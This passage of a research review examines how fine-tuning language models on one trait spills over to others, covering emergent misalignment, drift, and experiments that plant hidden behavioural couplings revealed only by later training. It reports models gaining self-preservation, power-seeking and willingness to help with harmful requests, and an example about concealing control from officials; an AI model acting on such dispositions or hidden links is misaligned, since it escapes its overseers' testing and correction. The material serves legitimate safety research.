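The reliability weights also cap some forecasts. For example, if claiming sentience and self-preservation both had a weight of 0.5, the forecast for that pair could not exceed 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, regardless of their loadings. When the team trained models to claim sentience, self-preservation rose by 1.10.

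### How much of this is human data

Claude made this forecast partly from a list of published figures and partly from memory. It could also read the trait definitions, test questions and scoring rubrics, which contain a lot of information that no personality study does. The forecast is therefore not quite a test of measured human correlations, and it is not a test of word associations.

Language models seem to reproduce the overall pattern of human traits fairly well. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared correlations between psychological scales in human data with those in model-generated scores. Gemini 2.5 consistently got the signs right but made the correlations too strong. This exaggeration has little effect on the forecast's score because the team scores it by rank.

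Individual figures are less trustworthy. The specification gives a correlation of about −0.45 between spitefulness and honesty-humility, citing *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness* (Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues, 2014). The paper's abstract lists nine traits and emotions positively or negatively associated with spitefulness, but honesty-humility isn't one of them. Anyone who reuses the specification should check its figures first.

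Hunter and colleagues judged the fine-tuned models by what they wrote in answer to ordinary questions. Giving them the same questionnaires as people would probably have produced misleading results. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) compared 56 models with about 21,000 people. People who agreed with statements describing a trait usually disagreed with statements describing its opposite, with correlations from −0.69 to −0.82. Among the models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, because many models tend to agree or disagree with everything.

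### The scores

The table shows how well each forecast matched the measured spillover from fine-tuning on sample answers.

| Forecast | What it requires | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other two models | Fine-tuning other models on the trait | 0.71 |
| Drift | Fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| System prompts on the same model | Prompting only | 0.58 |
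| Reinforcement learning on the same model | Another training run for the trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with no framework | Trait definitions | about 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | Training on data with no target trait | 0.34 |
| Human personality | Claude and the specification | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | Prompting only | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | The effect measured in the other direction | 0.18 |

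Hunter and colleagues didn't score every forecast on exactly the same cells. For instance, system prompts cover two of the three models, and Claude's forecasts also covered runs that lowered a trait. This makes little difference for human personality, which scores about 0.33 on the runs that raised a trait.

The top score may overstate how alike the models are. All three trained on the same 50 answers per trait, so an unintended cue in those answers would shift all three in the same direction. In a side experiment with an earlier version of the data, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models. Llama's traits tended to shift towards those of the model that had written the answers. The correlation was 0.90 with answers from Qwen3-8B and 0.71 with answers from GPT-4.1 mini. It was only 0.38 with answers from Nemotron, which could be due to chance.

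System prompts are the most practical way to predict drift here, since their effects match it without any training. Sample answers in the prompt are less dependable. They predicted the effects of fine-tuning well in the base model (0.67) but poorly in the finished Qwen assistant (0.16), where a quarter of the attempts failed to raise the trait they targeted.

Telling Claude to think about human psychology made no measurable difference. The team gave it ten briefs, including one based on personas and one based on the geometry of internal activations, and the scores ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35. The human personality brief scored 0.32, well within the range of 0.29 to 0.35 from three repeats of a single open-ended brief. Claude may, however, think about human psychology without being told to.

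On the eight pairs with the strongest human evidence, the human forecast reached 0.41, but this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 58 cells. Even if all 58 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.60.

Hunter and colleagues describe the human forecast as capturing roughly half the predictable signal, because its correlation is 0.32 and the three models' own matrices correlate with each other at only about 0.69. Squaring both correlations to compare shares of variation gives about 0.10 and 0.48, so the human forecast explains about a fifth as much variation as another model's results do. The team did each run once, so nobody knows how high a perfect forecast would score. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of each measurement is due to chance.

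The models predicted the effects of their own fine-tuning poorly. The team asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They asked the question directly, after a prompt about personas, and with five training examples in place of the trait's name. The models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for one of Claude's forecasts.

The symmetry forecast uses the measured effect of B on A to predict the effect of A on B. Its correlation with the measured effects was only 0.18 for fine-tuning on sample answers but 0.56 for reinforcement learning. Human correlations and cosines between word meanings always give both directions the same number, but they could still predict quite well despite the low figure for fine-tuning on sample answers. If the two directions correlate at 0.18, a forecast that got the average of each pair exactly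 right would have a correlation of about √((1 + 0.18)/2) ≈ 0.77 with the individual effects. The human forecast is far below that, so symmetry can't be its only problem.

The same trait had noticeably different side effects depending on whether the team raised it with sample answers or with rewards. This difference is harder for any association network to predict, because a network starts from the trait's name and would make the same forecast for both methods. The Persona Selection Model has the same difficulty, and Hunter and colleagues conclude that the model is right about the general direction but far from complete.

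### Why drift is hard to beat

The drift forecast uses only the measured trait's average change in other runs, regardless of which traits those runs trained. On average, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on a trait made the model claim sentience more (+0.72), help more with harmful requests (+0.56) and care less about the user (−0.99). These averages alone are enough to rank many of the cells correctly, because a trait that changes a lot in one run tends to change a lot in the others.

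Some of this drift comes from fine-tuning itself. The team also trained copies of each model on answers built in the same way but with no target trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved the same three traits in the same directions but much less, by 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34. Across all traits and models, the shifts from neutral training correlated with the drift at 0.46. The rest probably comes from something the trait datasets share, perhaps their many answers with a strong personality.

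In the finished Qwen assistant, trait scores drifted back towards those of the raw text predictor. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two models before this fine-tuning. Some of that correlation could come from scores moving towards the middle of the scale, but it was still 0.72 after the team allowed for this. Fine-tuning on almost any character seems to undo part of the training that made the model an assistant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly treats emergent misalignment as the erosion of existing alignment rather than the learning of new behaviour.

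This suggests an easier way to forecast drift. Anyone with access to both versions of an open model could measure the difference between them without fine-tuning anything, whereas the drift forecast requires a set of earlier training runs on the same model, which a developer may not have.

Drift scores 0.58 against 0.32 for human personality, but the two predictors contain different information. Drift captures which traits move easily, but not which training moves them. Within one model's column of the spillover matrix, it ranks the trained traits in exactly the reverse order, as it did in the small invented matrix, because it predicts each cell from the average of the others, and leaving out a high cell lowers that average.

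The human forecast does much better, at least for some traits, when it is scored on one measured trait at a time. It reached between 0.49 and 0.71 for narcissism, power-seeking, claiming superintelligence and helping with harmful requests. For these traits, it helps identify which kinds of training to worry about. Adding the two forecasts together would be an obvious next step, but Hunter and colleagues don't report trying it. An association network would need the same test, since it also gives no information about how easily a trait moves.

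### Where the human forecast worked and where it failed

The traits it predicted well are mostly dark ones, which agrees with a study that did measure people. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 318 people questionnaires on the Dark Triad and empathy, along with moral dilemmas, gambling tasks and games in which they could gain by lying. They also built a network of the traits, with links based on correlations rather than word associations. In that network, taking pleasure in other people's suffering appeared to be the main link between the three dark traits.

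Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on answers to such questionnaires, using as few as 36 items. The models also changed on the behavioural tests, in ways that closely resembled people with dark personalities. This supports using human trait correlations for this group of traits, but doesn't test them on others. Resemblance is also a looser standard than matching a ranking of cells written down beforehand.

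The forecast was poor for traits with no clear human counterpart. Its correlation with the measured changes was −0.14 for self-preservation, 0.12 for weighing probabilities against stakes, and 0.17 for taking aesthetics seriously. The poor forecast for self-preservation is unfortunate because harmless-looking training raised that trait more often than any other concerning trait. Training on claiming sentience raised it by 1.10, and training on rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57.

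The forecast's most embarrassing failure was on cooperation training. Cooperative people tend to be kind, so the forecast was that this training would make models kinder and less willing to do harm. Instead, averaged over the three models, help with harmful requests rose by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, while agreeableness and care for the user each fell by 0.52. Across all cells for cooperation training, the correlation between forecast and result was −0.44.

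Some of this is probably drift. Training on other traits also made Qwen3.5-9B more willing to help with harmful requests and less caring. Its average drop in care for the user (−0.99) was larger than the three-model drop after cooperation training, so that part of the result may have had little to do with cooperation. The rest could come from the model learning to go along with whatever the user wants. People might well associate "cooperative" with "compliant", so word associations could do better than personality correlations here.

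Training models to be spiteful had roughly the effects one would expect from people, including more help with harmful requests (+1.2), more punitiveness (+0.65) and more power-seeking (+0.43). But training on other dark traits hardly made the models more spiteful. The forecast rises in spitefulness were 0.3 to 0.6, but the actual changes were −0.05 after narcissism training, −0.17 after training to acquire resources and +0.12 after power-seeking training.

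This may be because psychologists define spite as harming someone else in a way that also harms oneself. Marcus and colleagues thought that Machiavellian people might not be especially spiteful, since they look after their own interests, but their data showed that they were. The fine-tuned models fit the original reasoning better than the people did, since seeking more resources gives a model no particular reason to give some up just to harm someone else.

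The effects were also one-sided for honesty-humility. Honest-humble training lowered narcissism by 0.59, but narcissism training lowered honest-humble by only 0.08. The forecast was a drop of 0.60 in both cases.

The forecast also missed some large effects. Training models to sound certain lowered agreeableness by 2.2, while the forecast change was about zero. The measured drop may partly reflect style, since a blunt, confident answer can look disagreeable to a judge that reads one answer at a time. The judge's close agreement with a second language model doesn't rule this out.

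### Three groups of traits

A single hub, such as the toxic persona, would make all the traits rise and fall together. Hunter and colleagues looked for such patterns with factor analysis, which psychologists use to find a few hidden variables that could explain why many traits vary together. Each model had 73 to 89 altered versions, and they treated each version like a person in a personality study, using the 19 traits closest to human personality. Before the analysis, they subtracted each method's average effect, which removes much of the drift.

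Three factors accounted for about half of the variation.

| Factor | Traits that rise with it | Traits that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking, flattery, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | |
| 2 | Agreeableness, care for users, care for animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | Honest-humble, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

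The same three factors appeared in all three models. Each model's version of a factor matched the other two models' versions at 0.92 or better on a scale where 1 means identical, while shuffled data rarely got above 0.58. The number of factors is less certain, because a standard check supported four for Nemotron and only one or two when the team used fine-tuning on sample answers alone.

In the models, flattery is in the same group as narcissism and power-seeking, and separate from kindness. Most people would not group it this way. Narcissism and honesty-humility are also separate in the models. Denissen and colleagues found that in people these are at opposite ends of the same dimension, so a forecast based on human correlations treats them as opposites. If the two are largely independent in models, it is less surprising that narcissism training did not change honesty-humility.

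Three factors are still few enough for a forecaster to use as hubs, but they leave out the other half of the variation and at least one important trait, self-preservation, which had almost no connection with any of them. In *Thousand-dimensional structure*, Africa and Irving (2026) of the research group Resolution argue that the number of ways in which a model's behaviours vary together is well above one but far below the number of its weights, and they guess that it is around a thousand. More than a handful of these can't be found in a study of 19 traits.

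### Opposites that aren't opposite inside

Kozlowski and colleagues could treat "kind" and "cruel" as two ends of one direction in a model's word table. If training worked the same way, raising a trait and raising its opposite would shift a model's internal activations in opposite directions, and the cosine between those directions would predict that raising one trait lowers the other. Hunter and colleagues tested this on an older model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with an earlier list of 24 traits. For each fine-tuned copy, they measured the average shift in its activations from the original model's on 50 neutral prompts.

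The cosines between the shifts for all 276 pairs of traits were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. All the fine-tuned models moved along a shared direction, which accounted for about 52% of the length of each shift. That alone would give two otherwise unrelated traits a cosine of 0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27.

Even with the shared direction removed, traits that pull a model's behaviour in opposite ways, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no further apart than random pairs. Of six behavioural factors in that earlier data, only the empathy factor appeared in the activations more than expected by chance.

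This is a setback for forecasting with directions taken from fine-tuned models, since the main appeal of cosines was that they can be negative. But the test may have been hard, because a neutral prompt gives a model little occasion to be caring or greedy, and its activations might not show much of either trait. Prompts that bring out the traits could give a different result.

### Side effects of character training

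*Side Effects of Character Training*, a smaller study, built a similar matrix from models trained on whole characters. Character training teaches an assistant to fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. The study scored 11 versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different constitution, against all 11 constitutions. These included constitutions for loving, humorous, mathematical, sarcastic, flattering and misaligned characters, and one called "goodness".

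EigenBench scores the models by having them judge each other. A judge reads two models' answers to a moral dilemma and picks the one that fits the constitution better. If the other judges rate a model highly, its own judgments get more weight. The result is an Elo score, like a chess rating. A gain of 140 points means a model's share of the judges' approval is about 2.2 times that of the original model.

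Training usually worked, with an average gain of 156 points on the model's own constitution. The exception was goodness, which rose by only 15 points after training on goodness itself and fell after training on any of the other ten constitutions, including the loving one. Because all ten lowered goodness, the drop is drift and does not require a special link between love and dishonesty. The loving character's drop does resemble the warm models' loss of accuracy, particularly because the goodness constitution starts with being honest when the truth is hard to hear.

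The study's most emphasized finding is a link between sarcasm and misalignment. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, compared with 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. At least some of the 140 points must come from judges that took irony literally. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to decide whether to hide its growing control over traffic signals from city officials. The sarcastic model mocks the idea as "delightfully Orwellian", and the judge marks the answer as favouring concealment.

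Other evidence connects sarcasm and misalignment, including the sarcasm features that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in GPT-4o. But the link seems to vary between models. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned the same kind of character-trained models on harmful data. All 11 characters, including sarcasm, made Qwen 2.5 7B more resistant to emergent misalignment, but sarcasm made Llama 3.1 8B far more vulnerable to it.

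Judges can also miss side effects if they look only for flagrant ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on different sets of rules and found no egregious misalignment in any of them. Subtler problems appeared in 15% to 40.5% of the trained models' answers, depending on the rules, and in 1% of the original model's. Some of those answers were flagged as politically sensitive, so the figures don't measure harm alone.

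The character study also gives a reason for caution about system prompts, which forecast side effects so well in the larger experiment. Prompting the original Qwen model with the mathematical constitution lowered its mathematical score by 26 points, while training on the constitution raised it by 223. When the team prompted the model to be misaligned, it mostly declined and gave such principled answers that its goodness score rose. Hunter and colleagues also found that system prompts failed to make either assistant more willing to help with harmful requests, though fine-tuning on 50 examples did. Prompts will help developers least in forecasting the side effects of the kinds of training that a model's existing safeguards resist.

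## Associations planted by training documents

Hunter and colleagues measured links their models already had, and they couldn't always tell whether one trait had brought out another or the training answers had contained cues to both. A cleaner test is to create a new link and see whether a side effect follows. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with invented characters in *Behavioral Couplings*. They call it a behavioural coupling when fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out another. Their experiment is the most direct evidence so far that an association learned from text can cause spillover.

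### Three invented characters

Ducky explains science in the voice of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing to conquer humanity. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees.

For each character, the team had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash write 1,000 documents of roughly 400 to 800 words in six styles, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with about as many words of ordinary web text. Then they trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b in two stages.

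The first stage trained all of the model's weights to predict the next token in each document. The second trained a low-rank adapter on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only one of the character's two behaviours. For Ducky, these were science questions answered in a duck's voice. The team then tested for the other behaviour with ten prompts, such as a user describing trouble with a friend. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and used a judge model to count how many of the 100 answers showed the behaviour.

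The other behaviour appeared in 0% of answers after training on the documents alone or on the behaviour alone. After both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, depending on the character and the model. For example, a model trained on the Ducky documents, and then trained only to talk like a duck, told users to let their friendships drift away. The pattern held when two other models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, judged the same answers.

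The zero after behaviour training alone rules out the problem that Hunter and colleagues had, because a hidden cue about friendship in the duck answers should have had some effect on a model that had never read about Ducky. The zero after the documents alone is more worrying for developers, because testing the model at that point would not reveal the coupling. The documents also left Qwen's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged; the largest drop was 2.2 percentage points.

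### Training on a similar behaviour

Training on the documents might have primed the model to show the second behaviour after any fine-tuning, which would be drift. To check, Hahm and colleagues took the Qwen models already trained on the documents and fine-tuned them on similar behaviours that the documents didn't link to anything. The Acaciawl model learned to prefer cats or eagles, the Quanquer model to express interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence, and the Ducky model to explain science like a schoolteacher or like Mickey Mouse.

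The coupled behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of answers, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the behaviour from the documents, a kind of difference that drift can't explain.

The documents may have taught some of this selectivity directly. The instructions for writing the Acaciawl documents include a rule that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. Learning this rule could make a model less likely to mention acacias after cat training. But the Ducky instructions contain no such rule, and the Ducky figures were just as low, at 0% for the schoolteacher and 4% for Mickey Mouse.

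### Joining two links

The team then tested whether linking A to B and B to C would also link A to C. They wrote another 1,000 documents for each character, pairing its second behaviour with a new one, and added them to the original set. The table shows the behaviours and the result for Qwen3.5-9B.

| | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (trained) | Loves owls | Interested in quantum mechanics and computing | Explains science like a rubber duck |
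| B (in both sets of documents) | Loves acacia trees | Wants to conquer humanity | Discourages human friendships |
| C (only in the new documents) | Favourite city is Gumi | Wants a Dyson sphere around Polaris | Recommends whisky as a present for classmates |
| Answers showing C after training on A | 100% | 71% | 64% |

C never appeared after training on the documents alone or after the behaviour training alone. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents, including the web text, and found none that described A and C as belonging to the same character. The new documents left out the characters' names, so a shared name can't explain the connection.

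Spreading activation predicts this result because activation passes from "owls" to "acacias" and then to "Gumi", even though no document connects owls with Gumi. The effect of fine-tuning spread along an indirect link of the kind that a random walk is meant to find.

The theory also predicts that the effect weakens with each step, but nobody has measured this properly. In the random-walk formula, if the only path to C is through B, then C's score equals B's score times the strength of the link from B to C, times α. With α = 0.75, C's score is at most three quarters of B's. The measured rates don't drop this way. C appeared in 64% to 100% of answers, while B appeared in 49% to 93% of the same model's answers in the original experiment.

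That comparison is too rough to count against the theory. The rates for B and C come from different questions, and an answer rate is a poor measure of activation. The rate for "Gumi" can reach nearly 100% once it is the model's most likely answer, so a strong link and a much weaker one could give the same rate. A better test would compare how much the probability of answering "Gumi" rises after training on owls with how much it rises after training directly on acacias. Adding a fourth and fifth behaviour to the chain would show whether the effect fades.

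It is somewhat surprising that the links connected at all, because language models have failed at a similar task with facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The four models, including GPT-4o, learned both facts and usually answered correctly when they could reason step by step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer correctly without reasoning first if the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact from the original training.

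The results may differ because the model has to find Hay and then recall her birthplace before it writes any of its answer to the question about Russ. Behaviour training gives the model much more time. Over the course of 1,000 examples, it could develop a preference for acacias, and from there it may need only one more step to get to Gumi. Hahm and colleagues also used 1,000 documents for each link, while each of the invented facts came in 30 wordings. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

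### Prompts, steering and the reverse direction

The coupling can appear without any behaviour training. Hahm and colleagues used system prompts to request the first behaviour from the Qwen models trained on the documents, and the second appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. The same prompts had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents. Prompting would therefore have been an easy way to find these couplings, though the wording made a large difference. Of three similar prompts about quantum mechanics, one produced the wish to conquer humanity in 62% of answers and another in 21%.

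Steering also produced the second behaviour. For Acaciawl, the team added the direction for loving owls while the model answered questions about trees. At the best settings, the second behaviour appeared in 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 90% for Quanquer and 70% for Ducky. These rates are probably too high, because they are the highest from a search over 32 layers and several strengths, with only ten answers per setting. But the same search found no such effect in a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

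The team also removed the component of the owl direction that lay along the acacia direction, making the cosine between the two exactly zero. Steering with the rest of the owl direction still produced the second behaviour in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. A forecaster relying on the cosine would have predicted no effect. The link between the behaviours must therefore depend partly on how later layers process the owl direction, which a forecaster can't detect by comparing the two directions.

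In an appendix, Hahm and colleagues reverse the training by fine-tuning on the second behaviour and checking whether the first appears. Owls appeared in 100% of answers after training on acacias, and quantum mechanics appeared in 97% after training on conquering humanity. But training the model to discourage friendships never made it talk like a duck. The team suggests that the training answers worked against the duck voice, because all 1,000 were in ordinary prose. If so, the result depends on the style of the training data as well as on the link between the behaviours.

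Before training the Qwen models on the first behaviour, the team trained them to be less likely to produce 1,000 examples of the second, a technique called unlearning. The first behaviour then appeared in at least 98% of answers and the second in none. Unlearning probably suppresses the second behaviour itself rather than its link to the first, and it only helps developers who already know which behaviour to suppress.

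### Links made without documents

Another experiment from 2026 created links by editing the model directly. The researcher called such a link trait entanglement, and began with one between writing in capital letters and loving owls. The researcher first trained a small adapter that made Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write in capitals, then froze it. Next, the researcher trained the model's own weights, alternating between answers that showed a love of owls with the adapter attached and normal answers with it detached. At the end, the researcher discarded the adapter.

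The finished model behaved normally. But when the researcher trained a new adapter to write in capitals, the model also showed the love of owls. Steering the model towards capitals or showing it examples in capitals also brought out this trait, but a system prompt asking for capitals had little effect. A developer who used system prompts to look for hidden links would therefore have found the ones Hahm and colleagues planted but probably missed this one.

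The researcher next attached the love of owls to emergent misalignment in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using an adapter trained on harmful financial advice. Afterwards, a new adapter trained on the same kind of advice made the model name the owl as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. Adapters trained on two other harmful datasets did so 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, although the editing had never used those datasets. The love of owls must have become linked partly to something that harmful datasets have in common, as expected if they all act through a hub such as the toxic persona.

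A similar method can weaken links that a model already has. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained a new adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the weights underneath it to answer unrelated questions as the original model would. This reduced broad misalignment from 26% to 11% after training on bad medical advice, from 50.9% to 26% for financial advice, and from 21.5% to 8.9% for extreme sports. The models still learned to give bad financial and sports advice about 90% of the time. By contrast, when Nadaf deleted the persona directions during training, the model also stopped learning the bad advice.

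Forecasts based on human word associations can't account for these edits. Editing a model doesn't change how people respond to "owl", so the forecast would stay the same even though the side effects could be completely different. Asking the model for its own associations might not help either, since the edited model behaves normally until something triggers the link.

### Invented links and ordinary ones

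The planted links are probably much stronger than most links that a model learns from ordinary text. Half of the text in the first training stage was about a single character, and the writing instructions required both behaviours in every document. The instructions for Acaciawl also described the two preferences as a marker of the character. In terms of free-association norms, the planted links are closer to the link between "brewery" and "beer" than to the one between "warm" and "dishonest". The experiment shows that a very strong link can produce a side effect, but a forecaster needs to know about hundreds of weak links.

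An attempt to shift a model's political answers through ordinary associations failed. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 100 answers each about its favourite sports team. One copy's training answers named only teams from the American South, and the other's named only teams from coastal states. Terry expected the two copies to diverge politically because many Americans would associate the South with conservative politics and the coasts with liberal politics.

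Both copies changed their political answers in much the same way. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Because each copy serves as a comparison run for the other, the shared changes look like drift, and the regional link seems to have contributed little. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model avoided. The copies also became less coherent. For example, one explained its support for abortion with a sentence about taco ingredients.

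This is one small experiment, and the chain from Israeli food to Israeli politics did work for Betley and colleagues. Still, the two cases look equally plausible, and a forecaster would have had trouble predicting which would succeed. Link strengths might distinguish them, but nobody has collected that data to check.

Ordinary documents may also be less effective than synthetic ones. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the features behind emergent misalignment and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same material did. This fits the finding that the Ducky documents had no visible effect by themselves.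 The villain stories could still have created links that only show up after further training.

Real models also go through a lot of training between learning about a character and being fine-tuned by a developer. Hahm and colleagues instead started with finished assistants and trained them on the documents, then immediately on the behaviour. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies that trained models on documents at an intermediate stage, before the training that turns them into assistants. In one study the effects persisted through reinforcement learning, but in another they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason. A link from the original training may therefore have weakened or disappeared by the time a developer fine-tunes the model.

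### A chain of links or a single character

Hahm and colleagues based their hypothesis partly on the Persona Selection Model, which explains their results without any links between behaviours. On this account, the model has learned about a character called Acaciawl, who loves acacias. Training on owls, but not on cats, is evidence that the model is now playing Acaciawl, which explains the selectivity. The result for Gumi also fits, because according to the second set of documents, anyone who loves acacias has Gumi as a favourite city.

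Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models are not playing consistent characters. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, retested the model trained on facts that match Hitler's biography. When asked "Who are you?", it often identified itself as Hitler. When a user asked "Who am I?", it was equally likely to answer Hitler, which a model consistently playing Hitler would not do. The team concludes that the model brings up Hitler and Nazi ideas in any context, which seems more like spreading activation than a persona.

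Graham and colleagues also asked models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and had a judge group the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. Frontier models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and the narrowly fine-tuned models were clearly less consistent. A model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was.

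A defender of the persona account can reply that the training damaged these models, since the insecure-code model also lost 16 points on a test of school mathematics. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to tell personas apart. That would make a character inconsistent, so the inconsistency wouldn't show that the character never existed. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the Persona Selection Model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. This evidence therefore doesn't contradict the account, but the lack of a prediction also makes the account harder to test.

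*Story Imprinting* (2026) complicates both explanations. It trained a model on 8,000 short stories about people. In half of them, a helpful character starts talking about bees when someone says not to do something. In the other half, a dismissive character starts talking about crows. After training, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. A second dataset swapped the bees and crows, in case one was easier to learn. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's habit.

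The stories never present the assistant as one of the characters, so they aren't direct evidence about who the assistant is. The original training also probably didn't include a persona that talks about bees. The researchers therefore suggest that the model matches its current internal state to similar states in the stories and continues in the same way. This could also explain why the Ducky documents had no effect at first, since an ordinary assistant has little in common with Ducky until it learns to talk like a duck. But an association network with a link from "helpful" to "bees" would predict the same result, so the experiment doesn't show whether links or characters are responsible.

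An easy first test would be to ask the Acaciawl model what the user's favourite tree is. If the model is playing a character who loves acacias, it should say that it loves them but have no reason to say that the user does. If "owls" simply activates "acacias", it may say that the user's favourite tree is an acacia too.

A small change would make the composition experiment a stronger test. The second set of documents could describe a specific second character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, but explains science like a stern professor. Training on the duck voice would then fit Ducky and rule out the second character. The persona account predicts that the model won't recommend whisky, because only the second character does. A chain of links predicts that it will, because the duck voice is still linked to discouraging friendships, which is linked to recommending whisky.

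The most decisive design would make every link equally strong, so that only the combination of traits identifies a character. Four invented characters are enough:

| Character | Animal | Drink | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owl | Tea | Acacia |
| 2 | Owl | Coffee | Oak |
| 3 | Eagle | Tea | Oak |
| 4 | Eagle | Coffee | Acacia |

After reading equal numbers of documents about all four characters, the model would learn to prefer owls and tea, and the researchers would then ask for its favourite tree. Owls and tea each appear with acacias as often as with oaks, so a network must give the two trees the same score. Adding a node for each character doesn't change this. Character 1 would receive two units of activation, one from owls and one from tea, while characters 2 and 3 would receive one each. Acacia would then get two units from character 1 and none from character 4, and oak would get one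 unit each from characters 2 and 3. The persona account predicts acacia, because only character 1 likes both owls and tea.

There is a hint that models combine evidence in this way. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects caused more misalignment than merging the effects of separate training runs could explain. If the model answered acacia in the four-character test, a forecaster would need to know which traits occur together in whole characters, because pairwise associations would not be enough. An even split of answers would favour pairwise associations, but only if the model could also state which tree the character who likes owls and tea prefers. Otherwise, it might not have learned the characters.

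## How far one trained trait carries to new topics

A model that has learned to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers on some other topics, while its answers on others hardly change. An association network between traits can't predict this difference. Researchers have had more success predicting it than predicting spillover between traits. Some measure how close a question is to the training data in the model's internal representations, and others use the rate of a behaviour on one topic to calculate its rate on another.

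### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues needed test prompts that leave room for a harmful answer. A request to translate a sentence, for example, leaves little room for one. They sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, then told a small model to be evil and had it answer each one. They kept the 822 prompts whose answers scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness.

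They then worked through 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. The six models had 14 to 32 billion weights, and the datasets were insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. Before fine-tuning, the team ran each model over the training prompts and the test prompts and recorded its activations at the last token of each. Averaging the activations for the training prompts gave the centre of the training data. The distance of a test prompt from that centre is

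distance = 1 − cosine(activation for the test prompt, average activation for the training prompts)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the training prompts average to (0.9, 0.3). A test prompt at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.82 with that average, so its distance is 0.18. A test prompt at (0, 1) has a distance of 0.68. The method therefore predicts that the fine-tuned model will answer the first test prompt more harmfully than the second.

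After fine-tuning, the Spearman correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations, so nearer prompts drew more harmful answers. The same distances had almost no relation to the evilness of the original models' answers (−0.07), so the pattern comes from the training rather than from some prompts being more provocative to begin with.

### How binning and layer choice affect the figure

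The −0.73 describes groups of prompts. The team sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and used the average evilness of each bin. Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts that has nothing to do with distance. If the relation is roughly linear and the remaining variation is independent from prompt to prompt, a correlation of r between single prompts turns into

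binned correlation = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

With r = −0.23, this gives −0.73, so distance could explain as little as 5% of the variation between single prompts and still produce the published figure. Distance would then help forecast which kinds of question will get harmful answers, but not the answer to any one question.

The team also reports the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, and choosing from dozens of layers can make the correlation look stronger by chance. With 42 bins and no real relation, the correlation at one layer would typically fall within about 0.16 of zero, but the strongest negative correlation among 50 independent layers would average about −0.35. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the effect is smaller in practice. The correlation was also negative across many layers, so choosing the strongest probably exaggerated the figure without creating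 the pattern. Still, someone who has to choose a layer before fine-tuning shouldn't count on a correlation of −0.73.

The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For Gemma 3 trained on insecure code, using straight-line distance gave a correlation with the opposite sign. Gemma's activations for different prompts point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length, so straight-line distance mostly measures the difference in length.

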